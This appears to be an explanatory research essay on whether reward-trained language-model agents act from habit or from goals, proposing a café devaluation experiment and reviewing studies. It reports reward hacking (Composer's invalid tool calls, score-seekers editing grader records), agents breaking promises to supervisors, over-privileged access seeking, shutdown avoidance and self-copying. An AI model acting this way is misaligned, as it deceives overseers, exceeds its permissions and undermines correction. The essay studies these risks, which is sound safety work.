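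The table doesn't cover every possibility. An agent like Garrett and colleagues' simulated planner could accurately predict what each response earns and keep responding because it infers that the devaluation doesn't apply in its current situation, so disabling a habit pathway wouldn't change its behavior.

### The missing experiment

The proposal varies how long the agents train, but the optimistic argument depends on how loosely reward is linked to their actions. Schulz's experiments with twin models varied this link, but they tested how quickly the models learned afterwards. No one appears to have varied the link in a language model's training and then devalued the outcome. That would be the most direct test of the argument, and existing methods are enough for a basic version.

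Suppose copies of a small language model order supplies for a simulated café. One order form brings oranges and another brings lemons. In each session, only one form is available, and the model either sends it or waits. It then sees what arrives and gets a reward of 1 if fruit arrives and 0 if not.

For the tightly trained copies, sending the form brings fruit 90% of the time and waiting brings it 10%. For the loosely trained copies, the figures are 55% and 45%. The fruit always arrives immediately, so the two groups differ in contingency, not delay.

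By the earlier calculation, the loosely trained copies need about 176 times as many attempts, so a fair comparison takes three groups:

- loosely trained copies, which train until they send the form reliably
- tightly trained copies, which stop when they send it equally reliably
- tightly trained copies, which make as many attempts as the loosely trained ones.

If the loosely trained copies differ from both of the other groups, neither skill nor the amount of practice can easily explain it.

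The experimenters then freeze the weights and tell half the copies in each group that the oranges have gone mouldy and the café will throw away any that arrive. They tell the other half the same about the lemons. They don't tell the agents to stop ordering, because obeying would only show that a model follows instructions. During the test, the agents don't find out what arrives.

Sensitivity is the percentage of sessions in which a copy orders the good fruit minus the percentage in which it orders the mouldy one. A copy that orders good lemons in 90% of sessions and mouldy oranges in 20% scores 70 percentage points, while one that orders them in 90% and 85% scores 5. Because neither fruit arrives during the test, any general drop in ordering affects both percentages and mostly cancels out.

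A low score could have several causes, and some extra checks would help separate them. The experimenters should ask each copy which form brings which fruit. They should also offer it a free box of mouldy oranges, much as psychologists offer a rat the food to check that it rejects it. A copy that takes the box may not have registered that the oranges are worthless. Finally, they should test unrelated skills, since a long run of noisy updates could damage the model.

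If the optimistic argument is right, the loosely trained copies will refuse the free oranges and correctly identify which form brings oranges, but will still send that form more often than either tightly trained group. The policy-gradient formula gives no reason to expect this. Under that formula, a looser link mainly slows learning, so copies that reach the same performance might well have similar scores.

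Even a result in the optimist's favour would not show whether the agent can plan. To test that, the experimenters could block the order form so that the agent has to ask a manager for access, which it never had to do in training. A copy that only follows a fixed routine when it sends the form should get stuck. If a copy instead finds the manager, argues for access and then orders more mouldy oranges, it is insensitive to the outcome but can still work out how to get it.

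## What changes when the system is deployed

The café experiment would deliberately make an outcome worthless, but releasing a model to customers doesn't. When a coding agent goes on writing programs after its training ends, its customers still want the programs. This makes it different from a rat that goes on pressing a lever for food it now finds disgusting, even though nobody rewards either of them. The agent would keep writing programs whether it acted from habit or had the goal of producing them, so an observer learns very little from ordinary use about which kind of agent the company has released.

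The end of reward isn't a good test either. A rat presses a lever less after the pellets stop because it is still learning, but a released language model usually isn't. According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), developers still do most of their work on these models before release, and the models don't improve from what happens to them afterwards. A released model may not detect that the rewards have ended, since it may never have observed any. It would carry on without reward whether it had learned habits or goals.

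### Motivations that earn the same reward

Training can't separate a habit from a goal if both earn the same reward. Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (2025) helps explain why. It treats a trained model as a collection of tendencies that gain or lose influence according to how much reward their behaviour brings.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, work out a simple special case. They imagine a model that contains several complete policies and picks one at random for each response. Policy $i$ has a probability $w_i$ of being the one it picks and earns an average reward $r_i$. Training changes only the probabilities. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that policies earning less than the best available reward, $r^*$, fade away. If two policies tie for the best reward, training increasingly favours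 whichever was more likely at the start. In their set-up,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j} = (w_i - w_j)(r^* - \bar R)$$

where $\bar R$ is the model's current average reward.

Suppose the model starts with a 50% chance of following a habit, a 30% chance of pursuing a goal and a 20% chance of doing the task badly. The habit and the goal earn the same reward. Training removes the bad policy and strengthens the habit relative to the goal. If the goal had started at 50% and the habit at 30%, training would have strengthened the goal instead. The formula has no term for what a policy aims at, so the outcome depends on the model's behavior before reward training. By that point, a language model has already imitated a great deal of human planning.

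Barzdukas and colleagues also built a mixture like this in Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, by teaching it to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused questions labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite, although the questions were identical apart from the labels. At first the model used each character about half the time. They then rewarded it for correct answers to the A questions only, and it almost always became Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions.

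The researchers deliberately gave the model both characters, so the result shows only that this kind of failure is possible. Rewards improved the model's behaviour in training but made it useless elsewhere, and this did not require either character to plan.

### An agent that closes support tickets

Suppose a company trains an agent to handle support tickets from its staff, most of them about being locked out of an account. The agent resets the password, writes a reply and marks the ticket closed. A program then gives it a reward of 1 if the ticket is closed and 0 if not.

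At least three different agents could do equally well in this training. One follows the routine that usually goes with a ticket. Another wants tickets closed, meaning that it chooses whatever it expects to get them closed. A third wants a high score, so it chooses whatever it expects the program to reward. Here is what each would probably do in four situations after release:

| Situation | Follows a routine | Wants tickets closed | Wants a high score | Do the predictions differ? |
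|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Closes tickets | Closes tickets | Closes tickets | No |
| The user no longer wants tickets closed | Carries on, unless the request triggers another routine | Carries on, and may work around the request | Does whatever it thinks will score | Not between the routine and the ticket goal; the score-seeker depends on its beliefs |
| The usual method fails | Repeats it, or tries another practised method | Looks for a new way to close the ticket | Looks for a new way to score | Yes for the routine; the other two differ only if the agent can score without closing tickets |
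| Extra system access is on offer | Takes it if training rewarded that often | Takes it if it would help close tickets | Takes it if it would help the score | Not if the observer sees only that the agent took it |

The user's change of mind is the closest thing here to a devaluation test. Suppose a manager asks the agent to leave tickets open for a week so that auditors can read them. The manager no longer wants the tickets closed, but an agent that itself wants them closed may keep closing them, and so may one that is following a routine. An agent that wants to help the manager would stop, but so would one with a well-trained routine of obeying such requests.

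The score-seeker's behavior depends on its beliefs about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this to tell a score-seeker apart from a model that does what its developers intend. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

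The models were copies of OpenAI's o3, saved partway through capabilities training and without any safety training. A late copy broke its promise 87% of the time if the documents had said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they had said it rewarded honesty. An earlier copy did so 40% and 24% of the time. In both cases, the late copy mostly did what the grader was said to reward, even though the leaders supposedly preferred the opposite.

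A fixed routine doesn't explain this well, because the two late copies faced the same task and differed only in what they had read. The result also goes against the idea that long training on rewards makes a model insensitive to consequences, since in these tests the model with more training was more sensitive to what it expected to earn reward. But the increase was clearer on some tasks than on others, and the released o3 may behave differently because it also had safety training.

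The routine-follower is easiest to spot when the usual method fails. If the password reset returns an error, the routine-follower tries again or gets stuck. The agent whose goal is closed tickets might find another script that does the same job, or mark the ticket closed while the employee is still locked out. The score-seeker might do either, or it might edit the records that the scoring program reads.

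An agent choosing a tool with more access than it needs is weaker evidence of whether it is pursuing a goal or following a habit. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose such a tool in over 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that agents do this more often after failures, and that telling them to use as little access as possible helps only slightly after repeated failures. The agents could be searching for another way to reach a goal, or they could equally be following a routine of choosing a stronger tool whenever a weaker one fails.

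Labelling each tool with how much access it gives made agents less likely to take too much access too soon. The labels helped every model that had the problem to a measurable degree, while irrelevant labels in the same format didn't help. An agent that wanted access for its own sake should have used the labels to find the most powerful tool, so at least some of the excess probably came from not knowing how much access each tool gave.

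### Whether a habit would be safe

Insensitivity to outcomes can be dangerous in itself, because it also means carrying on after being told that the result is unwanted. Suppose an agent has learned to delete the accounts of employees who leave, and a lawyer tells it that the accounts are now evidence in a court case. If the agent deletes them anyway, the evidence is lost even though the agent had no goal. Most of the agents in *Sticky Collusion* kept accepting unverified work after being told that the reward for it had ended, though nobody had told them that the work itself was unwanted.

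An agent can also acquire access out of habit. If the ordinary tools failed on a third of the training tickets, and asking for an administrator account then usually led to success, a policy-gradient method would make the request more likely. The agent might come to ask for the account whenever it saw an error message, or at the start of every ticket, even when the account was no use. It would build up permissions that the company never meant it to have, without any plan to gain power.

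*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) proposes using supervised fine-tuning and GRPO to teach agents to tolerate temporary failures and seek more access only as a last resort. If rewards can teach this restraint, rewards that regularly follow a request for access can presumably teach agents to request it too readily.

This can happen only if the request makes a real difference to the reward. If someone could show that every stage of training had a loose link between action and reward, there would be less reason to worry about it. But one stage with a tight link might be enough to cause it.

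An optimist can fairly reply that keeping power takes more than a routine. Once the company noticed the extra permissions, it would revoke them, change passwords and require human approval. Suppose the agent meets ten new obstacles, and its routine has an 80% chance of working on each. It gets past all ten only about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). An agent that can think of three independent ways around each obstacle, each with the same 80% chance, gets past all ten about 92% of the time. Flexibility matters more when there are more obstacles, so a real lack of it should limit sustained power-seeking.

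The limit protects less against harm that takes only a few steps, such as copying a confidential database with a permission the agent already has. A network also may not stay in its routine when something unexpected happens, since Bouton's rats returned to goal-directed control when they were surprised.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong target

How soon a routine breaks down depends on how varied the training was. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The game generates a new level each time, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

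Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the system stops doing anything sensible. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be able to achieve its developers' intended goal in the new setting.

It isn't clear whether the CoinRun agent had a goal. When Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of a level, it kept moving right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. It may have had the goal of getting as far right as possible, or a habit of moving right combined with good reflexes for jumping over obstacles. Either way, it coped with levels it had never seen, so a routine learned in varied conditions may keep working in more new situations than the optimist expects.

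Langosco and colleagues formally distinguish agents that pursue goals from "devices" that follow fixed rules by comparing how probable the observed movements would be under each. In their test on a small grid, a policy that always reached the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being an agent. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised one path and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The method needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes too hard to compute, so researchers can't simply run it on a language model.

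In another of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The researchers then reversed the ratio, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. According to the instrumental-convergence argument, an agent gathers resources because they serve its goal, but this agent gathered keys it couldn't use, probably because collecting keys had so reliably accompanied reward in training.

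More varied training can prevent some of these failures. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past it. Making a system more capable without correcting its target may make them worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the way a planner evaluates outcomes is biased, a better model of the world helps it reach the wrong outcome more competently.

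Simple agents can also have orderly preferences in situations their training didn't cover. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object such as a red cross in a maze, then had them choose between pairs of objects. They used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent. For about 90% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. These orderly choices don't prove that the agents planned, because an attraction to crosses might still be a reflex.

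Many of Brown and Young's agents went through two stages of training with different target objects, and what they learned to seek in the first stage still influenced their choices after the second. Both stages had a tight link between action and reward, yet the new rewards didn't erase the old preferences. A loosely rewarded stage would probably do even less to remove them, which is a problem for anyone relying on one such stage to make a model habit-like.

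Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent whose training rewards fit more than one goal, and suppose that it has learned one of them. They prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can choose whether to shut down.

According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), training does not constrain how much the agent values states it never visited. For any goal that favours shutdown, swapping the values of unvisited states gives a goal that fits training just as well but favours staying on. If there are nine ways to stay on, each shutdown-favouring goal has nine such counterparts. If all these goals are equally likely, the chance that the agent favours shutdown is roughly one in ten at most.

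The theorem can't settle whether training produces habits, because it assumes an agent that maximises expected reward according to some goal, which a routine-follower doesn't do. The assumption that all the goals that fit are equally likely is also doubtful. In Barzdukas and colleagues' model, policies that tie on reward don't end up equally likely, because training favours the one that started ahead.

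### Learning after release

Some systems keep learning after release, which can in principle weaken a habit that users no longer want. If the ticket agent received a bad reward each time it closed a ticket against the manager's wishes, it should gradually stop doing so.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and releases an updated model as often as every five hours. Edits from an updated model stayed in users' code slightly more often than those from an earlier version (up 2.28%), and users sent fewer dissatisfied messages (down 3.13%).

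Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. The company had been discarding training examples that contained invalid tool calls, and the model began making such calls on tasks it would probably have failed. Jackson and colleagues call this deliberate, but it may not have required a plan. As penalties made genuine attempts at hard tasks less likely, the invalid calls, which were never penalized, became more likely.

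At another point, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated rewards. Continued learning let the company correct its model, but also created more opportunities for the model to learn the wrong behavior.

A model with fixed weights can also learn if it can write notes for later. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested their own company's memory system on simulated customer service for a bank. After each conversation, the model found out whether it had succeeded and wrote down a lesson. Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often with this memory as without it. Showing the model the correct steps after each failure raised this to 2.6 times.

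Each lesson was a rule about what to do in a certain situation, so it looks a lot like a habit. The ticket agent's memory might contain a rule such as "when a reset fails, ask for an administrator account". Staff could find and delete that rule much more easily than a habit stored in the weights. But when Tablan and colleagues gave two models each other's memories, both did better than they had without any. A routine for gaining access could also spread this way to a model that had never earned a reward for it.

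*Position* (2026) argues that a static system is no safer than one that keeps learning, because as the world changes, the static system's behaviour either degrades or needs people to step in. But frequent updates may fix only the cases they cover. Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose policies answered questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refused later ones. Rewarding the model for answering 2025 questions made it answer those, and rewarding it for answering 2026 questions made it answer those too, but it still refused every question labelled 2027. The experiment guaranteed this result, because none of the model's policies answered 2027 questions. Even so, a developer who checked only the latest year would have thought each update had worked.

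Updates also come after the behaviour they correct. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* considers agents that judge a plan by estimating its value from past rewards. If the estimate is wrong about a new kind of plan, the agent finds out only by carrying it out. That may be too late if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or change its own reward. An update can come too late for an agent that doesn't plan, too. If the ticket agent deletes the company's only backups to close a complaint about a full disk, a bad reward afterwards won't restore them.
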